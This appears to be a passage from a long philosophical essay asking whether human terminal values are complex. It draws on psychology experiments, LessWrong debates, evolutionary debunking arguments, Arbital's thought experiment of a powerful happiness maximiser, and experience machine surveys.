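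*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on that. In the experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the experimenters swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters told them about the swaps, showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. In total, participants reported 92.1% of the swaps, either at the time or afterwards. They rarely identified a pair wrongly, so they were not just guessing. Ten people had said nothing during the experiment, and nine of them explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were looking at. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they did not report.

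The swaps were probably easier to notice here than in 2005, because there were more of them, there was no conjuring trick, and people had five seconds to look at the picture before answering. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swap, which is much closer to the original result, but 31 identified it later. Grassi and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 23 people and women's faces, and again found that people failed to report swaps they had detected. So it seems that people do accept a swapped choice and give reasons for it, but many of them know it was swapped. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence that people don't know what they want.

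The evidence from moral psychology has fared worse. Muehlhauser and Helm write that moral judgements shift with the smell of fresh bread, with whether people feel clean, and with a "fart spray" too faint to notice consciously. The spray is thought to work through disgust, making people judge wrongdoing more harshly even when the source of the disgust is unrelated to it. According to *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) found a small effect, but it was no longer distinguishable from zero after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* (2019) cites meta-analytic evidence of an effect when the disgust comes from a taste or a smell. The spray might therefore still work, but the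 general claim about disgust looks shaky.

Individual experiments have also produced awkward results:

- Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The harshest judgements came from the people with a hand in ice water, which is uncomfortable but not disgusting. In a second study, the vomit did lead people to recommend harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences.
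- *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* (2014) describes two small experiments with disgust cues that participants could not consciously perceive. The researchers expected harsher judgements. Instead, the 51 participants rated the acts in a set of moral dilemmas as slightly more acceptable after the cues, with an average of 2.63 against 2.46.

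Even a large and reliable effect would give little support to the claim that human values are complex. Suppose a bad smell made the gambler harsher towards a thief. She would hardly conclude that theft is worse in smelly rooms, and would presumably want to discount the smell. The finding would identify something that distorts her judgements, and even a complete list of such distortions wouldn't be a list of what she cares about.

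Muehlhauser and Helm recognise that people could be ignorant of their motives even if those motives were simple. After presenting the first two kinds of evidence, they therefore turn to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, to argue that what humans want is complex. Brains seem to value options in at least two ways. "Model-free" valuation favours actions that have brought rewards before, and might draw the gambler to a machine that once paid out. "Model-based" valuation looks ahead to the results, and might make her think of the unpaid rent. The brain may also add up separate values for an object's properties, and the total depends on things like what the person is looking at and whether they think they own the object.

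This makes a reasonable case that the way people choose is complicated, but Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that something simpler may lie inside it. People choose inconsistently, perhaps because several systems in the brain compete, only one of which they would endorse if they understood their own brains. In that case the model-based system might contain a "hidden" utility function that is more consistent than their behaviour. Muehlhauser and Helm also think that values might become simpler with reflection, and ask whether someone who could choose their own preferences would still demand regular ice cream. The paper's confident claim about complexity therefore covers only the values people have now. The thesis depends on the values people would have after reflection, which Muehlhauser and Helm guess may be simpler.

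### Means that look like ends

People can also try to find their terminal values by thinking about them. In *Means and Ends*, Gloor (2015) explains that people can easily come to value a means for its own sake if it reliably accompanies an end in everyday life. Few people make this mistake about medicine, which is obviously for health. Biodiversity is harder to judge because it usually comes with stable ecosystems, scientific knowledge and benefits to people, so someone who cares about all of these rarely has to ask which of them they value for its own sake.

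A thought experiment can separate considerations that normally go together, much as a laboratory experiment changes one variable at a time. Gloor imagines a rare species of rodent dying out with no effect on other species, on science or on anyone's enjoyment of nature. A person who sees no loss in this probably valued biodiversity as a means. Someone who still thinks the extinction is bad may value biodiversity for its own sake, or may be thinking of the animals that died.

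On the Free Range Podcast, the philosopher Ronald Sandler discusses a case that bears on this last possibility. He compares killing 1,000 common pigeons with killing the last 1,000 members of a species, and judges the second to be worse even though the number of deaths is the same. But the species' usefulness could explain the difference, unless one adds that it is useless. To isolate the value of a species, one has to hold both the number of deaths and usefulness fixed, and people who do so may still disagree.

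Gloor applies the same method to knowledge, whose value becomes doubtful if it makes nobody happier and serves no interest. Pain is the reverse case, since it is sometimes useful but always bad in itself. Treating a means as an end can still be sensible when the real end is hard to measure. The gambler might count the days since her last bet because they are easier to measure than progress towards a better life. But if she misses her daughter's birthday party because the hall is next to the arcade, she may be protecting the count at the expense of the better life it was meant to serve.

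To tell whether something is a terminal value, it helps to ask whether it would still matter if it led to nothing further. Yudkowsky adds to his penicillin example that he would not save his sister's life if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. That doesn't make her life a mere means, because something can matter for its own sake and still matter less than the whole planet.

Some people can't readily say what their terminal values are. In *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a staff member at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, recalls being asked for theirs, stammering something and going off to a corner to think some up. Someone who answers this way may have discovered values they already held, or may have invented some to satisfy the questioner.

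Even a good answer to a thought experiment is an immediate judgement about a case, so it is still a moral intuition, though better controlled than most. A commenter in the *Rationality Reading Group* on LessWrong observes that descriptive ethics studies how humans make moral decisions, and that what is actually right or good is a separate question. The experiments on faces, smells and brains are all descriptive. They measure motives and judgements, including some that people would disown once they learned what had caused them. To learn about terminal values, one would also have to know which of these motives and judgements people would keep in reflective equilibrium.

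## Whether complex intuitions imply complex terminal values

The inference from complicated minds to complicated values takes three lines:

1. People have a great many drives and moral intuitions, and no short rule summarises them.
2. Reflection keeps most of this complexity. What a person would value for its own sake in reflective equilibrium is nearly as complicated as the drives and intuitions they started with.
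3. So people's terminal values are complex.

Defenders usually argue for the first line and then assert the third. The evolutionary history in *Thou Art Godshatter* is good support for the first, but it concerns how people came to want things, not which of those wants they would still endorse after thinking them over. The older LessWrong Wiki entry moves from the first line to the third in a single sentence. It concludes that there is no reason to expect terminal values to reduce to one thing, because natural selection left people with drives that operate whether or not they serve reproduction. Even if that is right, it doesn't give a reason to expect terminal values to be complex. A later revision on LessWrong presents the evolutionary account as only "one hypothesis".

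The older entry also argues that if every human value is morally relevant, philosophers are probably wrong to look for general ethical principles that a person could grasp. But it concedes, in a passage people rarely repeat, that only some values may be morally relevant, and that these may "form a tractable subset". Someone who believes this can accept the whole evolutionary story and still look for a simple moral theory.

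The second line is stronger than the argument needs. Suppose reflection discards 950 of a person's thousand drives. The remaining fifty are still far more than a hedonist would allow. A defender therefore only needs what survives to be too complex for a short description. Reflection can also add complexity. Someone who starts with the rule "never lie" and then considers surprise parties, or a murderer asking where a friend is hiding, will probably end up with a longer rule.

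### Wei Dai's doubts about boredom

Wei Dai's 2010 post on complex values and simple outcomes took the complexity of value for granted, but his 2011 post "What's wrong with simplicity of value?" questioned it. Another LessWrong contributor, Yvain, had recently argued that much of what people seem to want is mere behaviour, which they might not endorse. Dai agreed that people's apparent values are complex, but he saw no reason in evolutionary psychology or anywhere else why the values they would endorse in reflective equilibrium had to be complex too, since people might discard most of their apparent values. He asked whether defenders of the thesis were relying on an intuition that one should turn as many behaviours as possible into preferences, and whether someone without that intuition could think their own values were simple without being wrong.

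A commenter replied with three examples to show that the thesis was about more than taste buds. The commenter asked whether Dai, given time to reflect, would really give up boredom, the desire not to have an outside agent optimise him too hard, or sympathy for other conscious humans. They claimed that most people who say they favour simple values would refuse to give these up.

Dai thought he might well give up boredom. It is an emotion that affects what he does, but he saw no clear reason to make it a preference, and he sometimes wishes he were harder to bore. He disliked the thought of a future in which everyone happily enjoys the same thing over and over, but this seemed to come from an aversion to things that are too easy. The only reason he could think of for that aversion was a wish to show other people that he likes a challenge, and he did not want to base his real preferences on that.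 After enough thought about the other two examples, he was also unsure why he would want to keep them.

He then decided that "keep" and "discard" were the wrong words, because people start with intuitions and have to create preferences from them. They therefore need a reason to include each candidate, not a reason to leave it out.

Much of the disagreement comes from this choice of default. The same person will end up with a long list of values if they include everything they have no reason to reject, and a short one if they include only what they have a reason to include. Applied strictly, though, Dai's rule removes too much. If sympathy were one of his terminal values, he should expect to find no further reason to keep it, and the same is true of pleasure. His case against boredom is better because there he found a motive he was not proud of, but he found it by introspection, and people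 are sometimes wrong about why they like things.

Other commenters suggested gentler ways to reflect. One would try to construct an equilibrium as close as possible to the apparent values they endorse now, which would probably be complex because those values are. One could instead define a simple, consistent set of values, but this commenter would hesitate to call them human values. Another commenter thought that reflection mostly ranks desires and seldom removes any. They approve of reading funny websites less than they approve of writing their novel, so the websites are a problem when the two conflict, but not after a good day's work on the novel. They thought deleting the weaker desire would be a mistake, because they might later find a way to satisfy both.

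This last reply is good, but it doesn't cover every case. When people disown a drive, it is often interfering with something more important, and that gives no reason to think the drive worthless when it doesn't interfere. But a gambler who would take a pill to remove her urge to play doesn't want the urge even when it interferes with nothing else.

Dai thought *Thou Art Godshatter* was meant to apply to everyone, so if its argument were sound, people who believed their own values were simple would be objectively mistaken about themselves. Without the argument, he wrote, defenders of complexity may have to settle for saying that such people's plans would be bad by the defenders' own values. That would be a reason to oppose the plans, but it wouldn't show that the people who hold them are mistaken.

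### Whether simple values are rare

One participant in the thread tried to fill the gap by shifting the burden of proof, and argued that we should assume values are complex until there is strong evidence otherwise. In this participant's view, only a few of the many possible values are simple, and a mind would have one of those only if something had built it cleanly, with an explicit goal in charge of everything else. Humans are not built like that and have "accidental complexity in every joint". The participant compared expecting all the information in a brain to reduce to a simple summary with expecting the air molecules in a room to gather in one corner and arrange themselves in a grid.

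Dai asked why all of that complexity should be relevant. Some of it plainly isn't, and he gave as examples the tendency of some people with Tourette syndrome to swear at random and the precise ease with which some people become addicted to gambling. The argument still needed a reason to think that a substantial part of the complexity is relevant, including for people who would want to discard it.

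The participant replied that this treated simple values as a serious possibility from the start and required others to argue against it. Something determines what a person values, the participant argued, and it is probably in the brain. Claiming that the relevant part has a rare property such as simplicity requires strong evidence. Without it, simplicity deserves no more attention than the claim that the future should contain a perfect replica of the participant as they were in 1995. Someone else asked why simplicity should count as rare, since much of mathematics is simple and one would have to argue that minds are not.

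This is close to the earlier argument from counting short descriptions and has much the same weakness, because people don't reflect by drawing values at random. They look for principles that cover many cases, and some care a great deal about finding as few as possible. That makes simple results more likely than a count of the possibilities suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

Recording the position of every molecule in a room would take an enormous file, but for most purposes an engineer can describe the air with its temperature, its pressure and a list of the gases in it. A system can therefore be extremely detailed and still have a short description of everything about it that matters. The amount of detail in the brain doesn't show whether a person's values are more like the pressure of the air or the positions of its molecules, which is the question the second line of the inference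 is supposed to settle.

Another commenter doubted that a liking for simple values would last. The commenter argued that people who understood psychology better would see how things can seem simple when they aren't, and would notice that the usual arguments for Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, apply to facts and not to values. This is a fair warning to anyone who believes in a simple moral theory because simple scientific theories have done well, unless they also believe in objective moral facts. But a person may find simple principles more compelling, as others find variety more appealing than repetition. If reflection has to work with intuitions, there is as much reason to include this one as any other.

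### Values that defend themselves

Another commenter replied that reflective equilibrium probably won't remove all the complexity of our desires, because many of them are self-defending. The commenter's examples were the desire for varied experiences and the desire to protect loved ones.

Wanting something can give a person a reason to keep wanting it. If someone who wants varied experiences stopped wanting them, they would probably have fewer. They value variety now, so they count that as a loss when deciding whether to stop. Similarly, a parent deciding whether to keep caring about their child has a reason to do so, because they would protect the child less well if they stopped, and they care about that now.

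Someone objected that many beliefs are also self-defending, and that this is little reason to hold them. A conspiracy theory can explain away all the evidence against it, but sensible people do not find it more credible for that reason. If values are partly beliefs about morality, people might reject the self-defending ones as false on reflection.

The strength of this objection depends on metaethics. A moral realist can say that a value, like a belief, might survive every round of reflection and still be wrong. But if an anti-realist defines a person's values as whatever they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, any value that survives is one of that person's values by definition. Most defenders of complexity on LessWrong were anti-realists, so they could answer the objection more easily than a realist could.

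A more serious limitation of self-defence is that it protects whatever values a person already has. A convinced hedonist will judge whether to become a pluralist by how much pleasure it would bring, and may decline. Some complicated drives also lack this protection. The gambler would take the pill for her urge to play, but would presumably refuse one that made her indifferent to her children. Boredom is somewhere in between, since many people would like to be less bored by paperwork but would not want to lose boredom altogether. The reply therefore gives good reason to expect that many people who start with several deeply held ends will finish with several. It gives much less reason to expect this of people who start with one, or to expect all of a person's drives to survive.

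### Every precise theory has details to settle

The commenter who made the point about self-defending values was more confident of another argument, which is that even the simplest moral theories turn out to be complicated when someone tries to make them precise. Take the theory that one should maximise pleasure and minimise pain. Anyone who wants to apply it to every possible situation has to answer questions such as these:

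- If two computers run exactly the same happy mind, does that count as one happy mind or two?
- Can a program become ten times more valuable by storing a number ten times as large in the register that represents its pleasure?
- If someone takes a complex AI whose experiences matter and gradually strips out its intelligence and memory, how does its moral importance decline?
- How should one compare worlds that contain infinitely many people?
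- Does the total amount of pleasure matter, or the average, or something less simple than either?

Changing even one answer can lead to a very different future. For example, under a theory in which large numbers in registers are valuable, the best outcome might be a universe filled with memory chips.

Dai responded that this argument makes human values complex only because it makes all values complex. The thesis had seemed to include the claim that what humans value is much more complex than what a pleasure maximiser values. The argument doesn't support that comparison, so a hedonist would not see the difficulty of the five questions above as refuting her view.

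The argument also replaces a claim about length with one about uncertainty. Suppose that a precise form of hedonism depends on 20 independent yes-or-no questions. Picking out the correct version from the 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities takes only 20 bits if the questions are already written down. Yet someone with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly has only a 12% chance of getting them all right (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The right answer may therefore be short but very easy to miss. In practice, writing down the questions could take far more space than the answers, since nobody has a formal definition of pleasure.

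Dai accepted that this might be enough to show that people are unlikely to get an AI's values right by writing them by hand. That is a useful result for AI developers, but it could be true even if only one thing is worth wanting.

Dai was not even sure about the practical advice. He suggested that someone who thinks some form of utilitarianism would probably capture their considered values might do better to work out exactly which form than to try to make an AI extrapolate the values of humanity. The other participant answered that the many utilitarians of the last sixty years had made little progress on such questions. Their theories still have large gaps, which they fill with intuitions about individual cases. Dai replied that until recently nobody had much reason to make the theories so precise, and that some of the problems were new. He also asked whether a person with no intuitions about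 one of the questions might be indifferent to the answer.

This last suggestion could make the problem much smaller. If a hedonist really doesn't care which of several ways of handling infinite worlds an AI uses, she can pick the one that is easiest to write down. But it is hard to tell indifference from uncertainty by introspection, and someone who has never thought about infinite worlds might care once she does.

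### How the method of reflection affects the result

In another LessWrong discussion, a hedonist argued for simplicity more bluntly than Dai had. The hedonist said that people have drives to value many things, but that these drives are not themselves values. Tribalism, for example, is a bias towards one's own group, and having it doesn't mean that one truly values the group's success. On this view, most people appear to have several terminal values only because they have not reached reflective equilibrium, and they will have just one when they do.

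His opponent asked what kind of reflection could have that effect, and described one he had used and later abandoned. He would find two cases in which he had strong feelings that seemed inconsistent. For instance, he wanted to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but did not want to kill a healthy patient to save five people with the patient's organs. He would go back and forth between the cases until one feeling weakened. The other feeling, and the principle he had thought of to explain it, became stronger.

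He came to distrust this method for several reasons. Choices in two different situations cannot contradict each other, so the conflict was only between the principles he had guessed at to explain them. He settled on simple principles partly because they were the easiest to guess. The feelings could also depend on irrelevant details. He cited an essay by Yvain, who found that endless passive bliss sounded good when he thought of Buddhists on lotuses and bad when he thought of addicts with needles. The order of the cases mattered too. Because he began with the trolley, he came to think of himself as someone who saves the most lives, and each later case pushed him further in that direction. If he had heard about the organs first, he might have gone the other way.

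The hedonist thought these were reasons to be careful, not reasons to give up the method, and that conflicts between values force people to decide what matters more. His opponent replied that deciding what matters more does not require keeping only one thing. There can be a conflict between making bald people happy and making people with hair happy, and nobody resolves it by ceasing to care about one of the groups. A person who values both knowledge and friendship can give each a weight:

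total value = a × knowledge + b × friendship

The weights a and b settle every conflict between the two values without eliminating either. The hedonist conceded that trade-offs do not guarantee a single value. He still thought that trade-offs can force people into conclusions that seem absurd to them, and that this pressure eventually leads to one value. He didn't show that it does, and consistency alone gives no reason to expect it.

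If the result depends on the method and the starting point, there may be no single answer to how complex a person's terminal values are. A commenter on Dai's post thought this made reflective equilibrium almost useless as a guide to building AI. He imagined that if he and Dai could each modify their own minds without limit, he would start by strengthening his safeguards against simplification, Dai would start by weakening his, and they would end up with very different values. Dai agreed that people could diverge, and thought they could do so just by thinking if they started with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts between intuitions.

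Gloor develops this problem in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He imagines ideal conditions for moral reflection, with a comfortable house by a lake, unlimited time, and an AI adviser that can simulate copies of you who met the same arguments in a different order. Even there, you would face many judgement calls. Years alone might distort your thinking, but if you invited friends, you might drift towards their values. You would also have to decide whether to trust the conclusions of a copy whose intelligence you had increased. Gloor calls a person's values under-defined if there is no uniquely correct way to identify them, even if we knew everything about that person.

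One of these judgement calls bears directly on the boredom example. Gloor cites Dai's remark that people's deliberation is closely tied to competition, including the need to show off intelligence, loyalty and wealth. Gloor suggests that without competition, reflection might be purer and more careful, or people might adopt extreme values that could not motivate them in ordinary life. Dai set aside his taste for challenge because it seemed to come from a wish to impress others. He would have to decide before reflecting whether this removes a distortion or a safeguard, and that decision could change his conclusions.

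Gloor thinks people can make real discoveries about what they value, but they also have to make some choices, and no one way of reflecting is best for everyone. This seems right, and it means the second line of the inference could be true of one person, false of another and indeterminate for a third.

### The same history as a reason for doubt

The evolutionary story explains why people have so many intuitions. An evolutionary debunking argument uses the same kind of story as a reason to distrust them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. In a debunking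 argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The argument is that selection shaped our values but doesn't track moral truth, so our values are unjustified.

Some of these arguments apply only to particular values. Dale and Saad mention attempts to debunk egoism, the desire for retribution, and favouring our own species. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not universal benevolence, an equal concern for everyone's good. It is easy to see why natural selection would favour creatures that put themselves and their families first, but not why it would favour creatures that care just as much about strangers, so benevolence is less likely to be only a product of selection.

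If arguments like this succeed, the evolutionary account of our intuitions undermines the claim people have used it to support, that human values are complex. The better it explains an intuition, the less that intuition counts as evidence about what is worth valuing. A person who accepted these explanations might reject one supposed terminal value after another and end up with a much shorter list, even though evolution had given them complex intuitions.

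However, a debunking argument can leave a simple theory of value intact only if it doesn't also debunk the values in that theory. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolutionary debunking applies to all our values. Natural selection influenced them greatly, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched truths that exist independently of us. This doesn't favour simple values over complex ones, because pleasure is as much a product of selection as tribal loyalty. It is arguably a more direct product, since animals evolved it as a reward for behaviour that spread their genes.

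Hedonists sometimes answer that pleasure is a special case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks they are mistaken, describes their argument as the claim that people can know the value of pleasure through a distinctive kind of access, which they lack for every other candidate. If this were so, debunking might undermine the other candidates but not pleasure. But hedonists would need to defend the claim about access separately, since facts about evolution don't establish it.

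Universal benevolence requires equal concern for everyone's good but doesn't specify what that good is. If a good life needs pleasure, friendship, knowledge and freedom, an impartially benevolent person values all of these for everyone. So even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, a simple theory of value needs a further argument about well-being.

Many defenders of complexity have the more basic reply that debunking works only if there is something to get wrong. Dale and Saad use etiquette as an example. Nobody worries that history has given us false beliefs about which fork to use, because our attitudes determine what good manners are. Street herself accepts this kind of reply. She is a constructivist, so she thinks moral facts are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure to people's actual moral attitudes. On this view, an evolved value is not a failed attempt to detect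 a truth. Yudkowsky's cheerful admission that his tastes for novelty and challenge came from evolution fits this view.

Evolutionary history still matters under constructivism. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose the right procedure has this person reflect with full information, including certain facts about evolution, and that they would then give up the belief. The belief is false by the constructivist's own standard, and the evolutionary facts are evidence against it. So even a constructivist can't assume that people will keep a complicated set of intuitions once they understand where it came from, since some people will change their minds and others won't.

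Two further points in Dale and Saad's paper make it hard to predict whether debunking would make values simpler or more complex. First, debunking lowers confidence in a value without showing that it is mistaken, so it may lead people to take seriously moral views they had dismissed as implausible, which gives them more considerations to weigh. Second, an AI that had learned to reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family, which has a similar origin, though Dale and Saad suggest that beliefs of this kind may be warranted. People can make the same mistake, and a person who debunks everything with a tribal history may end up with simple values because they applied the argument carelessly.

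### Adopting a goal and finding a value

Gloor and Spencer Greenberg both reject objective moral truth, but they draw nearly opposite lessons from the variety of human motives. Gloor thinks people can adopt simple goals without making a mistake. Greenberg, who calls his life philosophy Valuism, thinks that someone who claims to value only one thing is almost certainly wrong about themselves.

Gloor's central concept is the life goal, an objective that a person pursues for its own sake and with what he calls an optimising mindset. Such a person guards the objective against change, looks for better ways to achieve it, and doesn't confine it to one part of their life. A doctor may care deeply about saving patients in her hospital but never ask whether a different career or a donation would save more people. In Gloor's terms, she has a life plan, not a life goal. Many people have only life plans,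 and he does not think that everyone needs more.

In Gloor's account, people choose life goals much as they choose how to spend a weekend. Someone deciding between skiing and staying at home imagines both. If they choose skiing, they come to see staying at home as "lazy and boring" instead of "warm and cosy", and being cold as a chance to build resilience. If they choose to stay at home, the descriptions change the other way. Gloor thinks that whether a particular pull is a bias or a fundamental value likewise depends on a person's other motives and how they have come to see themselves, so it is not fixed in advance.

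If this is right, Dai could treat boredom as a nuisance and the commenter who questioned him could treat it as part of a good life, without either being wrong. One person can aim for as much pleasure as possible, which is a simple goal if we set aside the difficulty of defining pleasure. Another can aim to be a good parent, which Gloor thinks no single score can express. That goal is more like trying to satisfy an imagined judge who considers the parent's character and reasoning as well as how the children turn out.

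Greenberg and Ace argue instead from how the brain works. Many effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, say that they value only the total of happiness minus suffering. Greenberg and Ace think this is very likely false as a description of what these people's brains assign value to, because human brains aren't built to value only one thing and evolution would soon have eliminated a purely utilitarian brain in favour of others. They ask utilitarians whether they would let someone they love suffer terribly for a 1% chance of saving 101 strangers from the same suffering. A strict utilitarian should accept, since this prevents 1.01 cases on average and allows one. They also ask whether utilitarians would prefer a universe of tiny, mindless robots having orgasms to a slightly less happy one full of intelligent beings with goals of their own.

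Greenberg and Ace also argue that people who deny their other values often burn out. They think it is usually incoherent for someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truth to say that people "should" put total happiness above everything else they value, because it is unclear what "should" could mean.

The first argument is convincing as psychology, since it is hard to believe that any utilitarian feels no more for their own child than for a stranger. But "value" here means whatever the brain assigns value to, including drives and intuitions that a person might disown. With that definition, the inference at the start of this section no longer needs its second line, and its conclusion is no longer about what people would endorse. A commenter who knew the philosophical literature similarly argued that people value things in different ways, only some of which they endorse, and that it can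 make sense to act only on the values one endorses. Greenberg answered that his first two arguments were about human psychology, not philosophy.

Gloor's account also offers an answer to the question about "should". A person who does not believe in objective moral truth can still decide to live for the good of everyone, and can then say that she should help a stranger, given that goal. She may also love her sister more than any stranger, and regard this as a need she has to accommodate to keep going rather than as part of her goal. The argument from burnout can then guide how she pursues the goal, and perhaps show that she cannot sustain it, but it does not show that she never had it.

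That answer works only if her commitment is genuine, and Gloor sees that it may not be. He describes a woman with agoraphobia whose life goal is to have happy moments close to her house. This goal looks suspiciously like a way of coping with her fear. He is inclined to respect people's life goals but becomes doubtful when someone has not properly considered the alternatives and the goal is making them miserable. Some of the burnt-out utilitarians Greenberg and Ace have in mind would presumably fit this description. People also have an incentive to believe that they care only about simple and admirable things, so even a sincere statement of a life goal is not conclusive evidence of what someone values.

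A hedonist's comments on Greenberg and Ace's essay show how hard such claims are to check. He is a moral realist who considers preferences that conflict with hedonism irrational, such as a wish to count blades of grass when doing so makes nobody happier. As for what is good, he wrote, "everything comes down to pleasure on reflection." Another commenter asked how this differed from Catholic dogma, since other people find different things self-evident. The hedonist accepted that his opponents could say the same to him, and said that utilitarians could only trust that reason would prevail in time. His report is some evidence that careful reflection can lead a person to a single value, and other people's reports are evidence that it can leave them with many. But nobody in these discussions has reached reflective equilibrium, so each is predicting where their own thinking would end, and such predictions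 tend to match the views people already hold.

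## Whether one value can account for the others

A monist can shorten a long list of values without denying that people want the things on it. She can argue that they want all but one of them as means to the one that is left. Frankena's list, which Arbital uses to introduce the complexity of value, is a good place to try this. It has 18 entries, which fall roughly into five groups (the grouping is not Frankena's):

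- Being alive and well: life, consciousness, activity, health, strength, peace and security
- Feeling good: pleasures, satisfactions, happiness, beatitude and contentment
- Knowing and appreciating the world: truth, knowledge, understanding, wisdom, beauty and aesthetic experience
- Living with others: virtue, love, friendship, cooperation, a just distribution of goods and evils, reputation and esteem
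- Making something of one's life: freedom, power, self-expression, adventure, novelty, experiences of achievement, and harmony in one's own life

Some of the values on the list are already close to what a hedonist would say, such as "experiences of achievement", which a person can have without achieving anything. Truth and just distribution are not experiences, so a hedonist has to treat them as means to pleasure. She might say that knowledge cures diseases and that unfairness makes people resentful.

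### What a powerful happiness maximiser would keep

Gloor's thought experiment about the rare rodent removes everything that a species normally leads to. Arbital's test for reductions instead keeps the supposed end and gives whoever pursues it much more power. Suppose someone says that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. If that is true, they should be content to lose freedom wherever something else would make people happier, and the test is to look for that something else.

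A council that cares only about happiness will lift a night-time curfew if doing so raises the town's average happiness from 6 to 7 out of 10, and it will look as if it cares about freedom. A machine with the same aim and the ability to alter brains can set everyone's happiness to 10 directly. Letting people go out at night adds nothing to that score and may lower it, since free people sometimes make choices that leave them miserable. According to Arbital, such a machine would probably produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

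That world is a poor test of freedom in particular, because it lacks almost everything else on Frankena's list too. Someone might recoil from it because the brains have no friends or never learn anything. A better test would be a world that lacks only freedom, where wise and kindly guardians choose everyone's job, home and spouse, people end up happier than if they had chosen for themselves, and nobody resents it. Some people will still think something important is missing, and they probably value freedom for its own sake. For the others, the reduction may be correct.

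Friendship makes people happy through company, conversation and help. An agent that wanted people to be happy but had little power would introduce lonely people to each other. A powerful one could give them the warm feeling of friendship without a friend, or design a companion who is never tired, busy or in a bad mood.

Gloor illustrates this with two cases. In one, your life is already excellent, but you can enter a machine that will make it better still. The machine contains virtual versions of your loved ones, and a program computes their behaviour as the best response to yours. They have a point of view only while you are with them. Gloor thinks hedonism arguably implies that we love people for how they make us feel. He also gives the opposing view, that refusing to enter could be self-absorbed, a wish to feel special about the relationships one already has.

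In the other case, two people who promised each other unending love have been apart for 11 years. They searched for a decade, and each now believes the other is dead. They are queuing a few kilometres apart for machines that will soon reunite each of them with a virtual copy of the other. You can tell them the truth, or you can let them enter the machines and have their reunions sooner. If only experiences matter, it is hard to see what you would gain by telling them, yet many people would want to tell them anyway.

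The test also works on other single values. A reader commenting on the Arbital article proposed survival as an AI's first goal, with freedom second, because a species has to explore new strategies to survive new dangers. But a machine powerful enough to do the exploring itself could keep everyone alive in sealed bunkers. If the reader would object to the bunkers, he doesn't value freedom only because it helps people survive.

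Reasoning can often settle what a powerful maximiser would do, because that is a question about means. But judging whether its world lacks something important relies on moral intuition, so a monist who wants to resist the test will ask how far one can trust intuitions about such strange cases.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have argued about one such intuition for fifty years. In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagines an "experience machine" that can give you any experience you want. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, unaware of the tank and believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick expected people to refuse. His first explanation was that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

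The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes Nozick's 1989 version of the thought experiment, which removes some distractions. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, and you enter for the rest of your life. In the 1974 version, users come out every two years. In one survey, 9% of those who refused that version gave reasons such as expecting to find it depressing to come out.

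People might also refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever situation they are already in. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) looked for this bias by reversing the scenario. Participants imagined learning that they had spent their lives in a machine because of a mix-up. They could stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real lives. One group learned nothing about those lives, another learned that they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third learned that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

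Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine, and must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but told participants that he would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, went back to asking people what would be best for themselves. He told one group that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines.

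| Survey | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's 1974 scenario | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | About 55% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
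| Weijers, 2018 | Own life, much more enjoyable in the machine | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 68% |

### What reversing the scenario shows

People do not seem to weigh reality against pleasure in the same way every time, since 84% chose reality when they started there but only 54% did when they started in the machine and knew nothing about the alternative. De Brigard concludes that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a drop to 13%, but that figure comes from the version where real life is in prison, which gives even someone who cares a good deal about reality an excellent reason to stay in the machine.

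The comparison has weaknesses. Each group had only 24 students, so the percentages choosing reality represent 13, 3 and 12 people. Rowland points out that the reversal doesn't remove status quo bias but makes it favour the machine, which is now the status quo. The version with no details also doesn't promise more pleasure for staying, so a hedonist has no clear reason to prefer either answer.

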